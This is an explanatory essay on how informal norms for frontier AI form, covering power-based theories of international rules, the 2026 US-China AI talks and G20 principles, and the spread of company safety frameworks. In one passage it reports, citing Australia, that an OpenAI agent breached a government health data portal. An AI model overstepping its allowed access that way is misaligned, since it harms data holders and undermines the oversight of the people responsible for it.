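# Informal norms for frontier AI: how they are set, and whether early dominance shapes them

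## What informal norms for frontier AI are and who makes them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies and institutes that train these models, known as frontier developers, follow some informal norms, which are shared expectations that no treaty imposes. For example, they publish policies on dangerous capabilities and let outsiders test a model before its release. Governments hold similar norms for one another, such as the expectation that a person, not a machine, should decide on a military strike.

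People who study informal norms for frontier AI disagree about who sets them. Some point to powerful states, some to the leading companies, and some to weaker states and campaigners. Others doubt that the early norms will last long enough for it to matter much who set them. The practical worry is that the states and firms now in the lead may be writing rules that everyone else will still have to follow after that lead is gone.

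### From habit to law

A norm is a shared expectation about how certain actors ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), one of the most cited articles on the subject, defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The "ought" distinguishes a norm from a mere regularity, because an actor that departs from a norm meets disapproval or at least offers an explanation. If every developer happened to buy chips from the same supplier, that would be only a regularity, and nobody would reproach a developer that switched.

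Researchers can't observe a norm directly, but they can read the justifications people give for breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States' effort to explain why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. It would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against mines. They also distinguish a norm's existence from obedience to it, because otherwise researchers could not ask whether the norm changed anyone's behaviour. By the same reasoning, a company that releases an AI model without test results and then gives reasons for the omission has helped to show that a norm exists. If it gives no reasons and nobody complains, there probably isn't one.

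Finnemore and Sikkink treat a shared moral assessment as part of what a norm is, but another political scientist, Audie Klotz, quoted in *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics*, allows norms to be merely functional standards. Klotz's looser definition seems to fit AI better, because some of the expectations at issue, such as using a common format for incident reports, have little moral content and matter mainly because everyone follows them.

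An informal norm is an expectation that actors follow because of habit, reputation, reciprocity or pressure, not because a binding law or treaty requires it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a named actor that no court will enforce. The two often go together, but a company can promise something that nobody expects of its rivals, and a strong expectation can exist without anyone having signed anything. Binding law is a rule that a state or treaty imposes and a legal authority can enforce.

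Checking a powerful model for danger happens at every point on the scale from habit to law:

- Habit: developers test their own models, if only to find out what they have built.
- Informal norm: they publish safety assessments, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as existing practice, and which outsiders have come to expect.
- Voluntary commitment: in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, AI companies promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator check whether their safeguards work. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)
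- Binding law: the European Union's AI Act, which Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, class as hard law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites its category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" as an example of regulation that a model triggers by crossing a threshold.

How law-like an arrangement is depends on whether it is binding, how precise it is, and whether a third party has the authority to interpret and apply it. An arrangement can be high on one of these and low on another. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies. The accord creates no legal obligation, but it sets out a fairly precise structure in which each company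 is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside evaluator, and a board committee that hears from both. Its substance is imprecise. Business Standard notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both comply with tests of very different severity.

Lawyers call the middle of this scale soft law. In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues judged, on evidence they called preliminary, that the global governance of AI leaned mostly towards soft law. Binding law, at the upper end of the scale, has grown somewhat since then. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. Governments can agree on soft law faster than on binding law, and they give up less sovereignty.

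### The actors

Frontier developers hold the models and know the most about them. Many of these companies are in the jurisdiction of the United States or China, whose governments also bargain with each other. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Middle powers are other states with diplomatic or economic weight. Canada and Brazil have drafted AI laws, and Britain led the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a statement on international coordination over frontier AI. Among international bodies, the United Nations has passed a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, agreed on AI principles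 in 2019. Evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, test models that others have built. Campaigners press for norms from outside, as the Civil Liberties Union for Europe did during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

Gasser calls AI governance polycentric, meaning that it has several centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities and no final authority. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory in which national authorities launched 154 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021 and international organisations launched 166. These counts don't measure influence. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, records that critics of the OECD's work, for example, question how representative it is when membership is narrow and the G7 countries dominate.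 The paper also distinguishes "big N" norms, which governments promote for the conduct of states, from "small n" norms, the standards and protocols that non-state actors set. Small-n norms are unusually influential in frontier AI because companies run most of the training and testing.

### How the norms form

A norm can begin without discussion, when one actor does something, others copy it, and people come to expect it. Ball argues that the practices of frontier firms are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, because these firms tend to lead it in capabilities, market share and resources. This is a prediction in a policy proposal, not a finding, though safety frameworks (published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them) did spread from one developer to its rivals in roughly this way. A copied practice becomes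 a norm when a company that has not adopted it has to explain why.

Negotiators start from a text or try to agree on one. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two sides used different names even for the subject. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote of "AI", while the White House wrote of "SI" and said that the leaders had agreed to that wording. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, asked what would count as an incident. This could include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash.

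Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and this time the differences in wording affected the substance of what they had agreed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to a "major military operation". The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. According to China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage is broader than either of Bessent's phrases and does not mention the military. Both governments can endorse all three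 wordings without expecting the same conduct from each other.

In industry coordination, competitors agree on a common way of working. A company that tests its models for months loses time to rivals that do not, and an agreement that all will test removes that disadvantage. The leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the companies in the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Antitrust law is an obstacle. Ball points out that developers risk breaching it if they share safety information directly, and concludes that a third party, either a government or a private governance body, has to act as an intermediary. In practice the routes overlap. The president signed the accord, but the companies are to work out the standards among themselves.

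### The norms at stake

| Norm | What compliance looks like |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | A developer states publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. |
| Publishing test results with a release | A developer puts out the results of its safety tests together with the model. |
| Outside testing before release | A developer lets people it does not employ examine a model before the public can use it. |
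| Reporting incidents | A developer or government tells others when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. |
| Keeping humans in charge of military decisions | A state allows no AI system to launch a major military action without a person's decision. |

These norms differ in how easily an outsider can check compliance. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, though not whether its staff follow it. Compliance is much harder to check in military use. CIGI observes that a weapon with AI can look the same as one without it, that some systems can switch between operating with and without AI, and that an operator can update the software after an inspection. Other countries might therefore be unable to tell whether a state is sincere about human control.

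### Three claims about early dominance

Early dominance is a large lead in capability, resources or market share that an actor holds while the first norms are forming. Saying that it "shapes" norms can mean that it determines their content, determines who bears their burdens, or makes them outlast the lead. People often conflate these claims, but one can be true while the others are false. For example, a leader might determine all of a norm's content, and everyone might still abandon the norm as soon as the lead ends.

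The usual evidence that a leader shaped a norm's content is that the norm suits the leader, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Tallberg and colleagues sort explanations of international rules into those based on power, interests and ideas. Powerful states may design rules to get the outcomes they prefer. But states may also share a problem that the rule solves, or the rule may express a belief that had already spread widely (they note that national ethical standards for AI have converged quite a lot). In the last two cases, a norm could suit the leader perfectly even if the leader's power had no part in producing it. The test is therefore whether a different leader would have produced a different norm. This can't be tested directly, but it helps to look at rival drafts, records of what other actors asked for and did not get, and comparable fields with a different leader.

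Human control of military decisions is a poor test of whether early dominance shapes norms. If the accounts from Shenzhen are even roughly right, both governments profess to want it, and the norm would probably be much the same if China led. Whether there should be global rules at all is a better test, since Trump and Xi disagree about it in public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks with China. If Chan is right, the lead affected whether negotiations took place, but not necessarily their outcome. Power can also explain how widely a norm spreads without explaining its origin, since a large state may adopt a small state's idea and others may then follow the large state.

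A norm worded the same for everyone can be much harder for some actors to follow than for others. Ball's list of safeguards, for example, includes monitoring how people use a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this at manageable expense, but it is often infeasible for the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Thresholds can also shift burdens unintentionally. Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may not be able to comply.

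To see who bears the burden of a norm, we would therefore compare what each actor had to change and spend, relative to its size, once the norm took hold. The burden could fall more heavily on the leaders or on other actors. Outside testing that applies only to the most capable models, for example, falls mainly on the leaders. An uneven burden also does not by itself show that dominance shaped the norm. That again requires asking whether the norm would have formed under a different leader. For usage monitoring, the answer seems fairly clear, since it probably would not have become an expectation if an open-weight developer had been well ahead while expectations were forming.

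The claim about persistence is the hardest to establish. It requires evidence that the lead passed to someone else, that the new leader or most of the other participants wanted a different norm, and that the old one held anyway. The second condition is necessary because a norm that everybody still likes would survive regardless of its origins. The strong form of this claim is lock-in, in which an arrangement survives after the conditions that produced it have gone. Tallberg and colleagues report that in other policy fields, existing international rules shape later ones, but they leave open whether the same holds for AI. Frontier AI cannot yet provide a test, because its norms are only a few years old and the United States has not lost its lead. For now, the evidence has to come from older institutions whose founders have lost their lead.

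## The view that powerful states set the norms

On one view of international politics, the strongest states set the norms and everyone else adapts. Its defenders observe that any of several different rules would usually leave every state better off than no rule. States then disagree about which of these rules to adopt, and the most powerful state gets the one it prefers without having to bully others into a rule that harms them.

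### Krasner on global communications

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that the states he studied were mostly disagreeing over points on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements from which no party can gain unless another loses. Bargaining power can settle that kind of disagreement, but better information does not. He was responding to colleagues who explained international institutions as remedies for market failure, where states miss out on shared gains because they lack information or can't monitor one another.

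Krasner compared several fields of communication and asked which had an international regime, meaning an accepted set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures. Radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites) had none. In both fields, states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. A state can broadcast into another country or photograph it from orbit without that country's cooperation. The other country can at most try to jam the broadcast, and it can do even less about the satellite. In such cases, Krasner wrote, "Stronger states have simply done what they pleased."

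Issues in Science and Technology's *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age* recounts that developing countries and the Soviet bloc lobbied for years for a right of prior consent over satellite images, which would have let them review and possibly withhold data about their own territory. In 1986, when satellite imaging was already in practice, the UN General Assembly adopted principles on civilian remote sensing that did not mention prior consent. The article attributes the existing standards largely to long American efforts to make both military reconnaissance and civilian imaging legitimate.

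Regimes did form for the radio spectrum and for telecommunications, where even a strong state depends on others. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, and an international telephone call needs equipment at both ends. Before the 1970s, allocating the spectrum caused little conflict, because states mainly wanted to avoid interference. Conflict grew once they also cared about how the spectrum was divided, and according to Krasner, relative bargaining power mostly decided the results.

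Krasner's findings don't support the claim that early dominance has lasting effects. He found that earlier institutional choices had not constrained states much. When new technologies gave states new interests and capabilities, the arrangements changed to match. If norms for frontier AI work the same way, a leading state would determine a norm's content only while it led, and the next leader would rewrite it.

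### Two states and two rules

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) generalises the point about disagreement. States can nearly always arrange an arms, trade or environmental treaty in many ways, so they have to bargain over which version to adopt before they can enforce it. In an invented example of how power enters this bargaining, a strong state and a weak state can both adopt rule A, both adopt rule B, or fail to agree.

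| Outcome | Strong state gets | Weak state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt rule A | 3 | 2 |
| Both adopt rule B | 2 | 3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the strong state commits itself to rule A in a way it can't easily reverse, perhaps by building equipment that works only under A. The weak state then gets 2 if it adopts A and 0 if it doesn't, so it adopts A. If the weak state commits to B first, the strong state faces the same choice and adopts B. Whichever state commits first gets its own rule, and strength has no effect yet because the two states' positions are symmetric.

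If neither state can commit and both choose simultaneously, they may choose different rules. The game has an equilibrium in which each state picks its own favourite with probability 3/5 and the other rule with probability 2/5. Their choices then differ 13 times out of 25, and each state's expected payoff is 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by conceding the other side's rule. This is why states often settle for a rule they don't like much, and why each would like to commit first.

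An outside option is what an actor gets if it refuses an agreement and acts alone. Suppose the strong state's is worth 2.5, while the weak state still gets 0 without an agreement. The strong state will then refuse Rule B, which gives it only 2, even if the weak state has committed to B. It will accept Rule A, which gives it 3. If the strong state moves first, it picks A and the weak state follows. The weak state also proposes A if it moves first, because it can foresee that B would leave it with nothing. In both cases, the strong state gets A without using its outside option or even mentioning it.

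The strong state both wants an agreement and gets to choose it only if acting alone is worth between 2 and 3. If acting alone were worth less than 2, the strong state would still prefer B to no agreement, and the order of moves would again decide which rule is adopted. If it were worth more than 3, the strong state would refuse both rules and there would be no agreement, much as in broadcasting and remote sensing.

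In Krasner's article, power includes influence over who may play a game, who moves first, and what the payoffs are. Fearon argues that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to honour it, but also more reason to hold out for the version they prefer. So if governments believe that early AI norms will last, they may take longer to agree on any.

### Going alone, and agreement among great powers

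In the example the weak state gains from the agreement, even though it doesn't get its favourite rule. But Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that weak states can join an institution voluntarily and still end up worse off than before it existed. Suppose the weak state got 2.2 under the old arrangement, and the strong state, perhaps with a partner, then replaces that arrangement with a new one. The weak state can now stay outside and get 0, or join under rule A and get 2, so it joins. Gruber calls the strong state's ability to do this "go-it-alone power", and one of his main cases is Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement. Mexico had preferred that no competitor for American trade and investment have special access, but that was no longer possible once the United States and Canada had their own trade agreement. A long list of signatories is therefore poor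 evidence that a norm benefits everyone who signed.

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) extends the argument to regulation. Drezner measures power by the size of a state's internal market, because foreign firms will accept a large market's rules to sell there. By this measure the great powers of the time were the United States and the European Union. He argues that when the great powers agree, their rules become effective global standards, whatever smaller states, companies and campaigners want. When they disagree, each tries to recruit allies for its own standard, as the Americans and Europeans did over genetically modified food. In his account, international bodies matter mostly because great powers can move an issue to one when another doesn't suit them.

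Which states count as great powers in frontier AI is unclear. The European Union counts if market size matters most, and its AI Act is then a serious rival standard. If the ability to train the most capable models matters most, the great powers are the United States and China, and they could settle a norm by agreement, without Europe.

### Formal rules and informal exceptions

*Controlling Institutions* (Stone, 2011) argues that international organisations run on both formal rules, such as voting rights, which mostly protect weak states, and informal mechanisms, which exist mainly to serve powerful ones. The book uses this idea to explain why strong states accept organisations in which weak states have votes and why weak states join them, both of which would be puzzling if strong states always prevailed.

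This division is a bargain over time. A state with a good alternative to membership can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states can make that promise because leaving would hurt them more. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) describes the resulting exchange, in which weak states ordinarily have more formal control than their size would give them, and the other members let a leading state take temporary control when it cares intensely about an issue. If the leading state intervenes too often, the organisation loses legitimacy and other members may leave. If intervention becomes too burdensome, the leading state may disengage. Stone adds that the bargain is rarely an explicit contract.

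Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble and asks for policy reforms in return. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), he notes that the United States held only 17 percent of the fund's votes. But the executive board almost always votes unanimously and can't amend a loan programme that the managing director has negotiated with the borrower. Influence over the managing director's proposal therefore matters more than votes. The United States is well placed to exert that influence because it has the largest diplomatic corps and the best information, and the fund's headquarters are in Washington.

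Stone used the fund's own records of loan conditions from 1992 to 2002. If the United States intervenes as a favour to valued clients, it should make their conditions lighter, and it should intervene only when the borrower is both important to Washington and desperate enough to ask. He measured how many policy areas the conditions covered, not just how many conditions there were, and found this pattern. In ordinary countries at ordinary times, the fund's staff had broad discretion and adjusted conditions to local politics. His 2011 book traces US intervention through crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina. Other rich states had much less success at intervening, and the United States rebuffed Japan when it tried to do so on behalf of Indonesia and Korea.

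These results count against the idea that the fund is merely an American instrument, since American influence appears only in some cases, and against the idea that the staff had escaped all control. Later research broadly agrees that countries important to the United States get better terms, though scholars dispute how large the effect is. But the statistics concern exceptions to a rule and don't show who made the rule. The fund's history is better evidence for that. Its founding articles don't mention loan conditions. The United States insisted on them over the objections of the other members, and they became the normal way of lending. Substantial conditions applied to 26 percent of the money the fund lent in the late 1970s and to 66 percent by the end of the 1980s.

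Not everyone who studies informal governance puts power first. In the collection that Stone's 2013 article introduces, Kleine argues that informal practices in European Union lawmaking arose because governments needed to accommodate one another's domestic political problems. On this explanation, informality is useful to all members. Under Stone's theory, informality should be greatest where power is most unequal and where the leading state's interests are most volatile, a prediction that can separate the two accounts. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions.

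### States whose practice counts for more

International law has its own version of the claim that some states matter more. Customary international law arises when states generally and consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed, which set the boundary at an equal distance from each coast, had become customary and so bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. The International Court of Justice disagreed. It said that a treaty rule could become custom even within a short time, but only if state practice, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected", had been extensive and virtually uniform.

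Powerful states have relied heavily on this phrase. In 2006 the US government criticised a study of the customary laws of war by the International Committee of the Red Cross, partly for giving too little weight to states with more experience of armed conflict. In the stronger versions of the argument, a custom about a weapon can't form over the objections of the states that possess it. That would give the leading states in any new military technology something close to a veto over customary law.

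Critics reply that the court wrote about states' interests, not their power. Kevin Jon Heller's *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018) argues that weaker states can also be specially affected and could use the doctrine themselves. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that lawmakers and judges should take account of specially affected states, but that the term does not refer to a state's relative power.

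The choice between these readings would matter a lot for AI. The United States and China are specially affected by any rule on training frontier models because they would have to change what they do. But other states bear some of the harm when such a model goes wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that, according to Australia, an agent built by the American company OpenAI breached an Australian government health data portal. On Heller's reading, Australia's practice and objections should also carry weight. No court has yet had to decide this, and most of the norms are too informal and too recent to be custom.

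### The American position in 2026

The view predicts that a state with a large lead will resist rules that could bind it, and the American government has done so openly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Xi took the opposite position a few weeks later at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, and that Chinese officials wanted to base it in Shanghai.

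At a February 2026 summit in Delhi, disagreements over the wording delayed the final declaration by a day and twelve countries opposed signing, according to Antena 3's *Cel mai mare acord din istorie privind Inteligența Artificială a fost semnat* (2026), a Romanian report based on news agencies. The organisers broke the deadlock by adding that the guidelines were voluntary and non-binding. This brought back the United States, and 88 countries supported the text. If the report is right, the episode resembles the example with the outside option, since the others changed the text to keep in the United States, which could do without an agreement.

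The American government then took its own proposal to the G20, the group of the largest economies. Before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). All the members, including China and Russia, endorsed the resulting Carolina Principles in early September. Under the principles, governments should make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for AI, work more closely with companies when vetting new technologies, and consider the drawbacks of delaying useful products (Eastland, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*).

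This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a powerful state can write an AI norm. The United States announced what it wanted, and twenty members agreed to it within days. But the principles are non-binding, which made them easy to agree to. They also seem to be mainly about domestic regulation, so China could endorse them without giving up its proposed world organisation. The European Union already has an AI law and the bodies to enforce it. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen supported innovation at the meeting but warned of new threats and called for close international coordination. If a member later drops plans for an AI regulator and cites the principles, that would be much better evidence of influence than the endorsements.

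The G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally at their summit in Miami in December 2026, but any talks there between Presidents Trump and Xi may matter more. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who said that the United States was hollowing out the agenda and treating the summit as a setting for those talks.

### The dialogue, the incident channel and Shenzhen

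The two governments had already agreed in Washington in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits". China's foreign ministry also announced both, as part of an eight-point consensus. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

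The accounts differ on how much the leaders agreed and on what the talks are for. The White House reported agreement on the term "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a more careful Chinese statement that Beijing "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties can discuss the matter and seek consensus. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, also connected the talks to China's larger aim of giving the United Nations a central role in governing AI. The American government had rejected that role and presented the dialogue only as an arrangement between two countries.

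Trump's explanation for his reluctance closely fits the theory. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which is a reason it might not concede either. A state that expects its outside option to improve has little reason to accept the leader's preferred rule now.

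The incident channel that the two governments agreed on also fits Krasner's pattern. Neither needs the other's consent to train a more capable model, and they have announced no joint limits on training. An incident channel, however, is useless unless both ends work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. But market-failure theorists would expect the same pattern, because states that share a problem have built a tool to deal with it. The channel would support Krasner's explanation over theirs only if the two sides wanted different thresholds and the stronger one got its way.

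The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced even less text. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, as of 20 November, the United States had not published a readout, while the Chinese one promised greater cooperation on AI. The American version of the understanding on military AI therefore comes from Bessent's television interview. Bessent reported an agreement, whereas Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), following Xinhua, reports only that Xi urged the two countries to work towards human control. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

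Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. On the power view, these rules may matter more than anything the presidents said about AI, because restricting China's access to computing power makes it harder for China to catch up and so leaves it worse off without an agreement. But China can apply similar pressure. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. The American lead in AI models doesn't translate directly into bargaining power when China controls materials that American industry needs.

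### Whether blocking counts as setting a norm

The obvious objection to this view is that the two most powerful states have agreed on very little, when one might expect them to have produced more norms. They have a dialogue, an incident channel that doesn't define what counts as an incident, and one or two sentences about military decisions.

Holders of the view reply that preventing a rule is also an exercise of power. In remote sensing, the United States needed only that other states not obtain a right of prior consent, and they didn't. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued more generally in 1962 that researchers who study only the decisions people make will miss the power of those who keep an issue from coming to a decision. The American government has taken a similar position on AI, opposing global governance at the UN and new regulators at the G20 while keeping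 its own means of control at home. InfoCom reports that American officials examine the strongest models before release, through voluntary testing, and that in June the government temporarily halted two models made by Anthropic. A state that can do this may gain little from an international inspector.

The reply is reasonable, but if an agreement and the absence of one both show that strong states get what they want, no outcome could count against the view. To show that a state blocked a rule, we need evidence that others wanted the rule, that the state objected, and that the others gave way because of the objection. The dispute over prior consent meets this standard fairly well. The Delhi declaration may meet it, though the report doesn't show that the other governments had wanted binding rules. The lack of any American-Chinese limit on training does not meet it, because neither government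 is known to have proposed one that the other refused. The view would be hard to defend if a norm became established despite both governments' opposition and they began to comply with it.

It is also hard to say whether a different leading state would have blocked global rules less. Xi's support for a world organisation suggests that such rules would have done better under Chinese leadership. But China is behind, and a state that is behind has good reason to favour rules that restrain the leader. If China took the lead, it might well lose interest in them. In that case, the United States would be blocking global rules because it is dominant, and another dominant state would probably do the same.

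Blocking also can't explain the norms that do exist. Developers began publishing safety frameworks without waiting for the United States and China to agree, and the American government's campaign against new regulators doesn't explain why companies published the frameworks or what they put in them.

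## The view that leading AI companies set the norms

Developers published safety frameworks before the American and Chinese governments had agreed on anything about AI. People who think the leading companies set the norms regard this as typical. Before each release, a company has to decide which tests to run, which outsiders may see the model early, and what result would delay the release. Rivals who face the same decisions copy its answers. By the time legislators want a rule, several companies are already following a practice, and it is easier to write that practice into law than to invent another.

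The companies' main advantage is knowledge. Legislators who want to require tests for dangerous capabilities need to know which capabilities can be measured and what the tests cost. In 2023 most people who knew this worked for developers, or for evaluators that needed developers' permission to test their models. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) makes a similar argument about product and accounting standards: governments left much of the rule-making to private bodies with technical expertise, and interests that were well organised at home and spoke up early got more of what they wanted.

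In their classic 1983 article *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike because they imitate others when unsure what to do, their professional staff share ideas, and powerful outsiders such as governments press them to. The first two reasons fit the view that leading companies set the norms, but government pressure doesn't, so testing that view requires knowing why each developer adopted a practice as well as when.

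### Norms that begin in practice

The best-developed theory of how this could work comes from research on weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss objected that most studies of norms focus on deliberation, in which campaigners and diplomats argue over a principle and conduct follows. They argued that conduct can come first when weapons can select and attack targets by themselves. The people who develop, test and use such a weapon have to decide practical matters, such as when an operator can intervene and how much the operator needs to know about the target. Their decisions become routine, and the routine then defines what counts as appropriate, without anyone having stated a principle.

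In their 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss applied the argument to air defence, which armed forces have been automating for decades. As these systems became faster and more complex, operators often had only seconds to approve or veto what the computer proposed. Bode and Huelss argue that this weak form of human control came to seem normal. By the time diplomats in Geneva began discussing how much human control a weapon requires, many governments already owned systems with very little, which gave them a reason not to declare such systems unacceptable.

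The same could easily happen with frontier AI. Suppose a developer gives outside testers two weeks with a new model because that is all the schedule allows. If nothing goes wrong, the next team will probably plan for two weeks as well, and a rival that allows three will look generous, even though nobody has argued that two weeks is enough.

The theory has two limits here. A routine isn't yet a norm, so researchers still need to look for companies that feel obliged to explain themselves when they depart from it. Bode and Huelss also studied armed forces, which belong to states, so their work shows how practice can come before principle but not that companies set norms before governments do.

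### The safety framework, from company policy to law

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised that if tests showed a model had reached a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company would apply stronger safeguards before going further. One example of a threshold is being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

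OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It kept the conditional structure but scored each kind of risk separately as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its "critical capability levels" served much the same purpose as Anthropic's thresholds, but the first version was less definite about what would happen when a model reached one. Google DeepMind planned to put the framework fully into effect by early 2025.

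A few days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies publicly promised to publish frameworks like the ones three companies already had, and to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies later made the same commitments, bringing the total to twenty.

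By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, but no Chinese company. METR also counted how many of the policies covered each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
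| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

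METR's first version of this comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which used capability thresholds. Of the twelve policies, those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none. Cohere's policy mainly addresses malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are more familiar harms than the ones Anthropic had in mind. Later adopters thus copied the general form of the document more closely than they copied capability thresholds, its central mechanism. The counts may also overstate how similar the policies are, since they record whether a policy covers a subject and not how much it requires.

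The largest developers have converged further. The Frontier Model Forum's report on these frameworks named six member companies. All six had a framework, and every framework covered at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways. The report describes two kinds of threshold used in sequence. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer assesses it more closely and strengthens safeguards. The developer then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

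Developers have not agreed on what to compare that risk with. Some use a fixed historical baseline, such as what people could do with the tools available in a given year. Others ask how much risk their model adds to what is already available, including rivals' models. The Forum warns that this method can lead to "risk creep". If one company releases a somewhat dangerous model, the next company's equally dangerous model adds almost no risk, so that company can release it under its own policy. Copying among companies can therefore weaken a norm as well as strengthen it.

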